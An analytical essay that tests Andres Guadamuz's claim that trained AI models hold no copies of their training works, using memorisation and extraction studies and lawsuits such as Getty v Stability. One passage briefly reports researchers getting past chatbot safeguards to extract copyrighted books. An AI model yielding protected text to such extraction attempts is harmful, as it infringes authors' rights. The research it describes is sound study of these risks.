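# Andres Guadamuz's argument that trained AI models do not store copies of works

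## What Guadamuz argues

Andres Guadamuz is a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex who writes the blog TechnoLlama. He argues that a trained AI model does not store the works in its training data, and that to sue over a model, a copyright owner needs an output that reproduces a work. The question matters because if a model is itself a copy of the works it was trained on, anyone who distributes the model also distributes those works. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI.

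### From works to weights

A generative model is a network of arithmetical operations containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random. To train a language model, the developer's software feeds it a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next word. The software then compares those probabilities with the word that actually follows and adjusts the weights very slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this process across an enormous body of text. For image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which the British company Stability AI released in 2022, the software adds random noise to pictures and adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at removing it. As Guadamuz accepts, developers have to copy works to train either kind of model. After training, the developer keeps and ships the file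 of weights.

The weights in that file, as Lemley and Cooper describe them, hold statistical relationships learned from the training data, so the file is not organized like a folder of documents. The process that turns those relationships into an output is often partly random.

A text that occurs once in the training data usually leaves a faint trace, because billions of other adjustments move the same weights in other directions. A text that occurs thousands of times moves them the same way each time, until each next word is close to certain. The chance of producing a whole passage is the product of the chances of its words, so it depends heavily on the probability of each word. If the model gives each correct next word a probability of 99%, it reproduces a 50-word passage in full about 60% of the time. At 50% per word, it does so about once in a quadrillion attempts.

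Memorisation is the extreme case, in which a model retains a specific training item closely enough to reproduce all or a substantial part of it. Regurgitation is the appearance of that material in an output, and extraction is a researcher's deliberate attempt to bring it out or to measure how likely it is to come out. Memorisation is therefore a property of the weights. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) write in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* that when a model reproduces its training data, the data is also encoded inside the model in some form.

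An overfitted model has fitted its training examples so closely, including their accidental features, that it does very well on them and badly on anything new. Guadamuz treats memorisation as closely related to overfitting, though a reader commenting under one of his posts pointed out that duplication in the training data is a separate cause of memorisation, and a much more common one in language models. A model trained on ten thousand copies of a famous poem may be able to reproduce it word for word and still handle new text well.

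The relevant legal concept is the reproduction right, the author's exclusive right to copy a work, or a protected part of it, in any form. In British law, copying includes storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", according to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a commentary by the law firm Paul Weiss. So a stored copy can infringe even if nobody looks at it.

### The argument in steps

Guadamuz set out his position most fully in TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization*, a post from late November 2025. Taken together with his other posts, the argument runs like this:

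1. Training extracts patterns. From a great many photographs of cats, a model ends up with a general representation of cats, and it has no need to keep the photographs.
2. A model can nevertheless memorise some items, namely those that the training data repeat to excess. His examples are viral images, boilerplate text and famous poems.
3. That models can memorise does not show that a given model memorised a given work. The owner has to prove it of the work in question.
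4. Memorisation is not an exclusive right of the author. Reproduction is. Otherwise, he remarks, memorising a poem could land you in court.
5. So the proof is in the output. An owner who can show that the model is able to reproduce the work has a case, and one who cannot has only speculation.

The third step is hard to fault. Cooper and colleagues, who measure memorisation book by book, also start from the premise that copyright is about specific works.

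Guadamuz's argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which is weaker than it sounds. Copyright statutes don't need to mention memorisation if a memorised work in the weights is already a reproduction. Legally, a poem saved on a disk is a copy, but a poem in someone's head is not. The step helps Guadamuz only if weights are more like the head than the disk, which is the point in dispute.

Guadamuz moves between two versions of the fifth step. In TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, written on 22 November 2025, he called output "the only evidence of whether memorisation has taken place". In this version, the owner needs an output to prove what the model holds. Elsewhere he writes as though the output itself were the infringement, and memorisation "mostly irrelevant" unless it leads to an infringing output.

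The difference would matter a good deal to a developer. Suppose a chatbot recites a song, and the company then installs a filter that blocks the lyrics. If only outputs infringe, the filter prevents further infringement. But if outputs are merely evidence, the copyright owner can still use the transcript to argue that the weights contain the song, and ask a court to stop the company from distributing the model.

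### Why the model became the target

Guadamuz argues that rights holders turned to the question of whether models store copies because their early claims, which mostly concerned training, were failing. Developers generally use the training copies internally and do not publish them, and American judges have been inclined to treat such training as fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. The European Union has a text and data mining exception, which lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rights holder has opted out. Guadamuz concedes that the lawfulness of training is "still a big 'if'". He also does not expect many lawsuits over outputs in the near future, except from companies like Disney, whose characters every image generator can draw.

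In UK law, an article is an infringing copy if making it infringed copyright, or would have done so had the maker worked in the UK. If a model's weights are an infringing copy, each release of the model is open to challenge, even when the training took place abroad. British copyright owners have almost no other route, because copyright is territorial. In a TechnoLlama post of 6 November 2025, Guadamuz wrote that no AI developer was then training in the UK, so no owner could sue there over the training. The photo agency Getty Images took this route against Stability AI in London and lost on the point that month, while GEMA, a German collecting society for music, persuaded a Munich court that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics.

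According to Guadamuz, the rights holders' argument has changed. At first they described models as databases full of copies, but judges soon rejected this. Now they grant that a model is not a database, but argue that it still acts as a storage device because it can memorise works and sometimes reproduce them. Guadamuz attributes the change to tactics, and reports "a concerted effort" by "copyright maximalists" to push the memorisation story at events he has attended. He gives little support for this beyond his own impression. A simpler explanation fits equally well, which is that computer scientists were extracting training data from more and more kinds of model, and lawyers used the evidence. Guadamuz himself recalls that a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues seemed for a while to be the conclusive evidence the industry wanted.

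### Two claims about copies

Guadamuz makes two claims about what a model contains. The weaker claim is that a model does not contain copies of all, or most, of the works in its training data. The stronger claim is that it contains only learned patterns and no copies of works.

Guadamuz made the weaker claim in the TechnoLlama post on the Getty ruling. He wrote that a model's ability to memorise items "does not mean that a model contains copies of all training data". He was willing to entertain the comparison with lossy compression, the technique JPEG files use to save space by discarding detail, because a model described that way would still not hold everything. He accepted that an owner has a claim if the model has memorised their image and can output it, but argued that most owners are not in that position.

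Guadamuz (2026) made the stronger claim in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, a March 2026 post about a hearing at the Court of Justice of the European Union. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court, had asked whether judges might treat training and output as one continuous act, and had compared this to a book that someone copies unlawfully in one country and distributes in another. Guadamuz replied that the comparison fails because training yields an entirely different product, a model "which does not contain any copies as such". He offered a closer analogy, though he said he dislikes comparing machine learning with human learning: a person reads a copy in one country, then recites or summarises it in another. Szpunar (2026) has since devoted part of his formal opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* to the trained model itself.

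The weaker claim is enough to rebut an owner who argues that a model infringes simply because the work was in the training data. If the model has demonstrably memorised the work, the developer needs the stronger claim. Evidence for the weaker claim does not establish the stronger one, because a model that does not contain nearly all works may still contain a few.

The words "as such" may be meant to soften the sentence. If they mean only that a model holds no files in the ordinary sense, the sentence is true, and by Guadamuz's own account rights holders no longer deny it. But on that reading, it doesn't settle whether a model stores copies of the works it has memorised.

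In a late-November TechnoLlama post, Guadamuz defined memorisation as a model learning to "store and reproduce" specific training examples instead of the underlying patterns. On that definition, a model that has memorised a song stores the song. Less than a week earlier, he had objected to the Munich judges' use of the word "storage", at least as his translation rendered it. Yet in the late-November post he also called their decision "useful" for confirming that reproductions inside a model can fall within the normal reproduction right, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models never contain copies. Most of what he has written is consistent if he is read as making the weaker claim, together with a rule about proof, and using the stronger claim as a loose description of models in general.

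### From the collage dispute to the present

Guadamuz outlined the argument in August 2022, before the lawsuits, in TechnoLlama's *Copyright infringement in artificial intelligence art*. He divided the subject into an input phase, when developers gather works and train models on them, and an output phase, when the model generates something. He thought the inputs were mostly lawful and expected the litigation to focus eventually on the outputs, where he doubted there would be enough reproduction to infringe. He warned readers that he understood machine learning only as a hobbyist. When he asked the image generator Midjourney for Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, he got something similar but not the same, "almost as if the AI is drawing it from memory". He also accepted OpenAI's claim that it had dealt with regurgitation in its own generator, DALL·E, by having the system recognise duplicate images.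 He suggested that a copyright owner's best case would involve a famous character such as Darth Vader or Pikachu.

In January 2023 three artists brought a class action in California against Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt. Their lawyer, Matthew Butterick, called Stable Diffusion "a 21st-century collage tool" in *We’ve filed a lawsuit challenging Stable Diffusion*. In the complaint, the artists alleged that Stability had stored compressed copies of their pictures in the model, and that every image the model made was therefore a derivative work, meaning a new work based on existing ones.

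Guadamuz answered within days, in TechnoLlama's *Artists file class action lawsuit against Stability AI*. He explained that a model works with a latent space, a compressed map of features in which similar things lie close together. He compared this to a room with cat pictures in one place and dog pictures in another, except that the model keeps representations instead of the pictures themselves. A model that held copies of its training data, he wrote, would be "an unwieldy behemoth of unfathomable size". He accepted that training involves some temporary copying, but denied that the images end up in the model.

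His reply was strongest against the derivative-work theory. The artists had shown no output that came close to reproducing one of their own pictures, and by their logic the owner of any of about five billion images could sue over anything the model produced. He called this "homeopathy copyright". He proved less about storage. The size of the file is evidence against the idea that the model holds all the pictures, which is close to what the artists had pleaded, but it doesn't rule out that the model holds some of them.

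He also predicted that the storage claim would probably "fall easily" once experts testified. In July 2023 the judge said he was inclined to dismiss "almost everything" in the complaint, according to Law360's *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*, but he let the artists revise it. According to a July 2026 notice beneath the TechnoLlama post, the case was still moving through the Californian court, with some claims dismissed. Guadamuz's later remark that judges quickly shut such arguments down is therefore slightly overstated.

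Guadamuz (2023) posted a draft of the scholarly version, *A Scanner Darkly*, online in February 2023, and the journal GRUR International (2024) published the article a year later. It deals mainly with British law. In the abstract, he asks whether using works to train AI infringes copyright and whether the outputs do. He hypothesizes that existing exceptions may cover most inputs, while the lawfulness of outputs may depend on the individual case. Neither question covers whether the model itself is a copy. That issue has no obvious place in a division between inputs and outputs, and the dispute has since moved to it.

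In the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, Guadamuz (2025) again separates inputs from outputs and argues that litigation over outputs may matter more. His example character was Darth Vader in 2022 and Iron Man in 2025.

Guadamuz's treatment of memorisation has changed. In 2022 he described it as a defect that OpenAI had repaired. By November 2025 he was calling the fact that models can memorise uncontroversial, and the focus of his argument had shifted from how models work to what a copyright owner can prove about a particular model. Posting as Andres (2026), he told his blog's readers in August that he had been too busy to write much there because he was working on an article about memorisation.

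## The argument from size, and what image models have reproduced

Guadamuz argued in 2023 that a model full of copies would be impossibly large, but he gave no figures. In TechnoLlama's post on the Getty ruling, he quotes a passage in which Professor Brox, an expert witness at the trial, compares the image dataset LAION-5B with the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.4. The dataset takes up around 220 terabytes, while the weights come as a single file of 3.44 gigabytes. Guadamuz remarks that the disparity "continues to impress judges".

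The dataset is about 64,000 times as large as the file. LAION-5B lists roughly 5.85 billion images, which average about 38,000 bytes each in the download. Dividing the file equally among them gives about 0.6 of a byte per image, or 4.7 bits, which is enough to tell 26 pictures apart.

The developers trained on only part of LAION-5B, and researchers give different figures for how much. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) report in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* that version 1.4 was trained on more than two billion images and then on a selection of 600 million. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, put the training set at 160 million. Even with 160 million images, the model file has only about 21 bytes per image, the length of four short words, so it still cannot hold the whole training set.

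But an average does not show how the space is distributed. A 3.44-gigabyte file has room for about 34,000 pictures of 100 kilobytes each, or about six in every million that LAION-5B lists. According to the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Brox's evidence was that the weights cannot store "all training images". The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion does not itself store its training data, but also that it can produce images nearly identical to training images. According to the agreed technical primer, a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorise individual images.

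The figures therefore support only the weaker claim. The trial did not test the stronger one, because Getty accepted that the model stored no copies of its works and offered no evidence that the model had memorised any.

### Compressed copies

A lossy image format such as JPEG stores only numbers, from which software computes an approximation of the photograph, yet nobody doubts that the file is a copy. Butterick argued that a diffusion model is legally "no different than an MP3 or JPEG", since it too can rebuild a picture from numbers. The comparison does rebut one defence, that weights hold no copies because they are only numbers.

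Butterick, however, applied the comparison to all five billion images. JPEG commonly shrinks a picture to about a tenth of its size, and most pictures on the web are already compressed. No known method could shrink them by another factor of 64,000 and still recover each one. Guadamuz is therefore correct to reply that even a lossy compressor would not hold everything.

In October 2023, Judge William Orrick required the artists in the Californian case to explain how the model contained compressed copies, according to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*. He let the theory go forward in August 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *Artists Advance ‘Compressed Copies’ Theory in Stability AI Suit* (2024) reported. At that stage a judge decides only whether an allegation is plausible enough to proceed.

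### Looking for the copies

Lawyers usually call the work of Nasr and colleagues the Carlini study, after its co-author Nicholas Carlini. The team took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Generation starts from random noise, so the same caption normally gives a different picture each time. When at least 10 of the 500 were almost identical, the researchers compared them with the training images. They found 94 matches by a strict measure of pixel distance, and 109 when they also judged by eye.

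One of the extracted images was a photograph of Ann Graham Lotz from her Wikipedia page, which the model produced when prompted with her name. It differed from the original by 0.031 on the team's scale. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on average, so Butterick's comparison is close to literally true for this photograph. About 35% of the extracted images carried an explicit notice restricting their use.

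At 100 kilobytes each, 109 pictures would fill about 0.3% of the weights file. The size argument could never have ruled them out.

AI companies' lawyers have divided the 109 matches by the 175 million generated images to get a rate of about one in 1.6 million. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) objects that they should divide by the 350,000 images his team tried to extract, which gives about one in 3,200. He doesn't want lawyers to rely on that rate either, because his team was looking for leaks of private information and wanted a lower bound that nobody could dispute. But those 350,000 images were the most duplicated in the dataset, so the rate for an ordinary picture is probably lower.

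Guadamuz cites Carlini's essay as a warning against using privacy research in copyright disputes. The essay does give that warning, and Carlini adds that his team found no Getty pictures. But he also calls it "factually incorrect" to say that a model can't reproduce any training images. He writes about the Lotz photograph that "the only possible explanation" is that the model has stored a picture of her somewhere inside it.

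Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released. They extracted 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated training images. They then tried 500 outliers, images unlike anything else in the data, and recovered three, each of which occurred only once in the training set. With the same method, they recovered none of 10,000 outliers from Stable Diffusion. The researchers attributed the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset, so a result from one image model does not reliably predict the result from another.

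Somepalli and colleagues used a looser test, counting a generated picture as replicated if it contained an object that also appeared in a training image, apart from minor variations. Small models that they trained on 300 or 3,000 celebrity faces reproduced whole training pictures. When they used the full dataset of faces, the closest matches were very similar but not identical. They detected no replication in a model trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of images.

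Guadamuz would expect this, and later work supports it. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bonnaire and colleagues, which found that memorisation begins later in training in proportion to the size of the dataset, while the point at which a model starts making good pictures stays about the same. A developer with a lot of data can therefore stop training between those two points.

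Stable Diffusion was trained on far more data than any of the small models, but it still replicated pictures. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* traced some of its outputs to objects in the training images. *Image Generators Copy Training Data* reports that 1.88% of the generated images scored above the similarity level at which the researchers saw obvious copying. The team searched only 12 million of the training images for matches, which would make the figure too low, but they also used captions from the training data as prompts, which would make it too high for ordinary use.

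### Duplicates and captions

In his late-November post on TechnoLlama, Guadamuz cites Somepalli and colleagues for the finding that image replication is "almost exclusively driven by image duplication", and adds that developers can fix this by cleaning their data. The team's second paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023), contradicts him. It lists the team's earlier work among the studies that took duplication to be the main cause, then reports that captions play "a similarly important role".

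They tested this by repeating pictures in the training data. More repetition led to more replication when every copy of a picture kept the same caption, but to less replication when the copies had different captions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 likewise tended to reproduce heavily duplicated pictures only if their captions were also alike. The researchers compare a highly specific caption to a key that retrieves one particular picture.

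*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) makes a more careful version of Guadamuz's claim, that heavy duplication seems to be necessary for memorisation but not sufficient. Even this is slightly too strong, because Imagen reproduced three pictures that appeared only once in its training data.

Cleaning the data reduces copying. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 removed duplicates before training, and the model almost never reproduced the duplicated pictures that Somepalli's team had identified. But when that team ran 100,000 prompts written by real users, about 1.2% of the results were likely duplicates of training images. A few of these were false alarms, such as pictures with very plain textures, but the search covered only about 40% of the dataset, so it probably missed other duplicates.

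Removing duplicates may not fully explain the improvement. Stable Diffusion's text encoder, CLIP, turns a prompt into a fixed number of vectors and fills the unused places with padding. According to *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026), much of that padding nearly duplicates the vector that marks the end of the prompt. This repetition strengthens that vector's influence and makes memorised pictures more likely to appear. Version 2.1 dropped the repeated vectors, and that change alone substantially reduced exact copies.

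### Later work on image models

Sharma and Martiniani recovered memorised pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without using any captions. They started from an arbitrary picture, obscured most of it with noise, had the model remove the noise, and repeated this with the result up to 10,000 times. In one run the output settled on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles, and later on a room with a white couch. Online sellers paste different artworks into pictures of both rooms, and Somepalli and colleagues had already traced both to duplicated training images.

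The experiment removes one possible objection to the earlier studies, that a detailed caption might supply part of the picture. It used no caption, so the room must have come from the weights. However, it was mainly the room that persisted, while the artworks for sale on the wall kept changing.

Attempts to remove memorised pictures have had mixed results. Some researchers have tried pruning, or deleting the weights that seem responsible. According to *Finding DoRI*, this only conceals the pictures, because a specially made input can bring them back, and the memorised material seems to be spread throughout the model. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, instead steer the model away from the training image during generation. This works well against both exact copies and templates, but it changes the output and leaves the weights unchanged.

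Newer models copy less exactly. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) describes a template that Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced in full. Version 3.5 produced only some recognisable elements of it, such as a person in a particular pose, but the researchers could still match the distorted picture to its source. Whether such elements amount to a substantial part of a work would depend on the picture.

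### Iron Man

Most of these studies looked for particular training pictures. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, they got a recognisable one, but they did not count it because it did not closely match anything in the training data. That makes sense in a search for near-identical pictures, but copyright can also protect a fictional character in poses that nobody has drawn before.

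Guadamuz concedes in his TechnoLlama blog post about the Getty ruling that "the model has remembered what Iron Man looks like" and can reproduce him.

This concession weakens his argument more than he allows. A model presumably learns Iron Man as it learns cats, from many different pictures, none of which has to be stored in the weights. But the look of Iron Man, unlike the look of cats, belongs to Disney. For a famous character, the learned pattern may be exactly what copyright protects, so saying that a model contains patterns instead of copies doesn't help. The size of the file doesn't matter much here either, since one representation of the character serves for thousands of pictures.

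### How much text could a model hold?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of language models directly in *How much do language models memorize?*. They treat a text as memorised to the extent that having the model lets someone write the text in fewer bits. Some of that saving comes from general knowledge, because a model that has learned arithmetic helps to compress a sum that was never in its training data. To exclude this, the researchers trained small models on strings of random tokens, the units of text that language models process. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes exactly 704 bits of information. The strings followed no general rule that a model could learn, so any saving had to come from memorisation.

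As the researchers added more strings, the total a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. File size therefore greatly overstates what a model can hold, which is a point in Guadamuz's favour. If the higher figure also applied to Stable Diffusion's 890 million parameters, the model would have room for about 4,000 pictures instead of 34,000, which is still far more than 109.

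A language model with eight billion parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes at this rate. A novel of 100,000 words takes up about 600 kilobytes as plain text, so the model could hold about 6,000 novels, or several times as many if they were compressed. That is still a tiny fraction of the text such a model is trained on. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, about 520 for each bit of capacity.

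These figures are rough, because the largest model in the capacity test had 20 million parameters, and a model with eight billion is 400 times as large. Morris and colleagues also tested a related formula, which predicts how well one can tell whether a text was in the training data, and it held up well on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. But the capacity per parameter varies with the design of the model and the test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 bits per parameter for another family of models, which would reduce the 6,000 novels to about 1,300. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of two to four bits from earlier studies, one of which measured stored facts instead of random strings.

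The models in the random-string test also could only memorise, whereas a commercial model needs much of its capacity for grammar, facts and other things that make it useful. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised less of each passage as the dataset grew. With enough data, they completed passages from their training set no more often than passages they had never processed. This is the best evidence for Guadamuz's view of the average text. However, the researchers had removed duplicates with unusual care, and a commercial training set may contain a famous novel many times, both whole and in quotation.

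## Whether memorisation is rare, and whether only outputs can prove it

Famous novels are a good test of two of Guadamuz's claims about language models: that they rarely memorise anything except much-repeated text, and that only an output can show that a model has memorised a particular work. He made both claims in a late-November blog post on TechnoLlama and repeated them with five other scholars in an academic article, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues, 2026). Citing the blog post, he and his co-authors write that there is no reliable way to infer from the weights, in advance, whether a model has memorised a given work: "The proof lies solely in the output." Google supported the research project behind the article, though the authors say they worked in full academic independence.

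### Testing a model without making it write

When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can test the model for memorisation without having it write anything. They take a passage of 100 tokens from a book and run the model over it. At each point in the second half, they note the probability that the model gives to the real next token, given the text so far, and then multiply the 50 results:

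P(second half, given first half) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

This is the chance that the model, prompted with the first half of the passage, would produce the second half word for word. If every token has a probability of 0.986, the product is about 0.5, so the model would succeed in about one attempt in two. At 0.9 per token, the product is about 0.005, or one attempt in 200. Many words in ordinary prose have plausible alternatives, so the chance for a whole passage is normally close to zero.

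Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, counted a passage as memorised if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it word for word, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. To check for false alarms, they tested Meta's Llama models on four books published after the models' training data ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no other passage reached a trillionth of the threshold.

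### Two hundred books

The team applied the test to 200 books and 14 models, moving through each book ten characters at a time. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and other developers used for training. The team picked half of the 200 at random and half deliberately, including bestsellers and books by authors who were suing Meta.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, less than 2% of the typical book's text was in passages that passed the threshold. Guadamuz's summary of the study, that memorisation of books is "extremely rare" with Harry Potter and *1984* as outliers in one model, is fair for the typical book.

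But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised effectively all of *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For 43% of the Harry Potter book, the model had at least a one in two chance of continuing the text word for word. When the researchers gave it the first few words of the first chapter, it generated nearly the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

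About 49% of *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly chosen titles, also passed the test in the same model. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved* the figure was about 12.5%, but it rose to nearly 80% when the researchers prompted the model with 800 tokens of the book instead of 50. Llama 3 70B gave similar results to its successor, and the other large models had also memorised a good deal of some popular books. Guadamuz may have read an earlier version of the study, which covered only 50 books according to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026).

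Memorisation also depends on the developer. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models of about the same size had memorised only 3.9% and 5.8% of *The Alchemist*.

A low average is compatible with all of this. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, yet Cooper and colleagues point out that it had memorised the whole of *1984*. The results varied widely among the writers who sued Meta. Less than 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* was extractable from any model, but with longer prompts, most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers conclude that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorisation. This supports Guadamuz's demand for proof about each work, but saying that memorisation is generally rare does not answer a copyright owner who has such proof.

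### The "less than 1%" figure

Guadamuz also relies on "another paper by Carlini et al", whose title he doesn't give, which he says found that memorisation occurs in less than 1% of cases. The most likely candidate is *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which Bonadio and colleagues cite for the rarity of memorisation. But that paper estimates that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, had memorised *at least* 1% of its training data, so if it was his source, he misreported a minimum as a maximum.

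The researchers prompted GPT-J with random passages from its training data and counted a success only when it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Some text is so predictable that any decent model could complete it, so they ran the same test on GPT-2 XL, which was trained on different data. With passages of 1,000 tokens, GPT-J succeeded about 7% of the time and GPT-2 XL about 2%. The estimate of at least 1% covers only text that GPT-J could complete and GPT-2 XL could not.

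An earlier study by Carlini's group is sometimes cited for a much smaller number, 600 memorised examples in GPT-2. In his essay for lawyers, Carlini writes that it is wrong to treat 600 as the total, because the team checked only 1,800 candidates, by hand, and 600 of those were memorised.

Part of the essay does help Guadamuz. Carlini says that his studies are worst-case tests that use adversarial prompts, and that much of the text they extracted from ChatGPT was dull boilerplate. Carlini and colleagues also note that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, reportedly seldom outputs memorised code in ordinary use. But the essay also describes Carlini's studies as lower bounds on the amount of memorisation. Both descriptions are accurate, because adversarial prompts produce memorised text far more often than ordinary use does but still miss much of what the model has memorised. The studies may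 therefore overstate the risk of an infringing output and understate how much protected text is in the weights.

Carlini adds that people probably should not cite the 2022 study in a copyright argument. That advice applies to Guadamuz's 1% figure as much as to the rights holders' examples.

### Repetition and its remedies

Guadamuz's claim that memorisation comes from repetition is better supported. In the 2022 study, a model with 2.7 billion parameters completed 53.6% of the passages that occurred about 100 times in its training data, while models seldom completed passages that occurred only a few times. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern for popularity, with a correlation of 0.70 between the number of ratings a book has on the website Goodreads and the share of it they could extract. A model will probably not memorise an ordinary news article or an obscure novel.

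But his examples of repeated text leave out bestselling novels, whose owners have the most to lose and the most money to sue with.

As with images, developers can reduce but not eliminate memorisation by removing repeated material before training, which is called deduplication. Carlini and colleagues compared models with 1.5 billion parameters, some of them trained on deduplicated data. Removing exact repeats cut the memorised share from 3.6% to 1.2% among passages that had occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data. For passages that had occurred more than about 100 times, deduplication made no difference. The researchers suspect that some near-copies remain, since no method can catch every variant in hundreds of gigabytes of text. A bestseller is likely to be hard to deduplicate, because it circulates in different editions, file formats and excerpts.

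Larger models also memorise more. Within one family, they memorised two to five times as much as the smaller ones, and the researchers expected still larger models to retain many passages that occur only a few times.

### What the weights can prove

The probability test is a reliable way to tell whether an open-weight model has memorised a particular work, contrary to the 2026 article's claim that weights offer none. The test requires the weights and the text of the work, and Cooper's controls suggest that it hardly ever gives a false positive. The article cites Cooper's study, but as evidence that memorisation is rare.

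A narrower version of the claim holds. Nobody can list the works a model has memorised by inspecting its weights, because the test works only on a text that the researcher already has. A negative result is also weak evidence that a text was not memorised, because a short prompt can fail to extract memorised text. The figures for *Beloved* show how much can be missed, and in a sample weighted towards repeated text, Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of passages with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450.

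Commercial developers usually keep their weights private, and outsiders often can't see the probabilities either. An author who suspects that a closed chatbot has memorised their work must therefore rely on its outputs, unless a court orders the developer to run the test. Guadamuz's rule describes that author's position quite well, but only because the author lacks access, so it doesn't apply to models that anyone can download.

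He could reply that the probabilities are outputs, since the model computes them from a prompt. But then the rule gives a developer little protection, because the owner could prove memorisation without the model ever producing a sentence of the book.

### Books from commercial chatbots

Outputs from closed models have meanwhile become easier to find. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words, in the right order. These were the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

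| Model | Share of the book | Longest stretch | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also returned more than 94% of *1984* and of two public-domain books. Most of the other runs returned 10% or less, but even a small percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok returned came to about 3,700 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel from July 2025, too recent for any of the models to have trained on, and got nothing.

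Bonadio and colleagues answer that the extraction cost far more than buying the book, that it took thousands of adversarial prompts, and that Harry Potter is a statistical outlier. They support the first point by quoting the researchers' remark that extracting a whole book often cost over $100. That was true of Claude, but extracting three quarters of the book from Gemini cost less than a coffee.

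The article also describes the prompts inaccurately. It refers to a "sliding window" attack, but that is Cooper's test on open models, and the researchers here used a different method. Only GPT-4.1 required thousands of attempts, and it returned the least text. The researchers had to overcome safeguards to get Claude and GPT-4.1 to continue a book, while Gemini and Grok complied with the initial request. Still, none of this was ordinary use, because the researchers adjusted each system's settings to get as much text as they could.

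The objection about the choice of book is the strongest of the three. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose titles that Cooper's team had already found to be highly memorised, and they make no claim about books in general. By late November 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's app, and newer systems may behave differently.

The article uses these objections mainly to argue that chatbots won't replace books in the market, and cost and effort matter to that argument. The objections have little bearing on whether the model memorised the book, because the thousands of words it reproduced can only have come from its weights.

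### Passages from plot summaries

Liu and colleagues tested many more books. They fine-tuned (further trained) three commercial models to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors, none of which they had used in the fine-tuning for that test. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single verbatim stretches of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to make the models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

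*Once more, with feeling*, in the freelance journalists' newsletter The Freelance, overstates the study's findings in concluding that they "ought to settle the issue" of whether AI models make copies. One reason is how the researchers measured coverage. They generated 100 versions of each passage and counted every run of at least five words that matched any part of the book. In the tests across different authors, coverage averaged about 49%, but more than three quarters of those words were in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in runs of more than 50 words, or roughly 3% of the text.

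However, GPT-4o returned a substantial share of a few books in runs of more than 50 words. These runs covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

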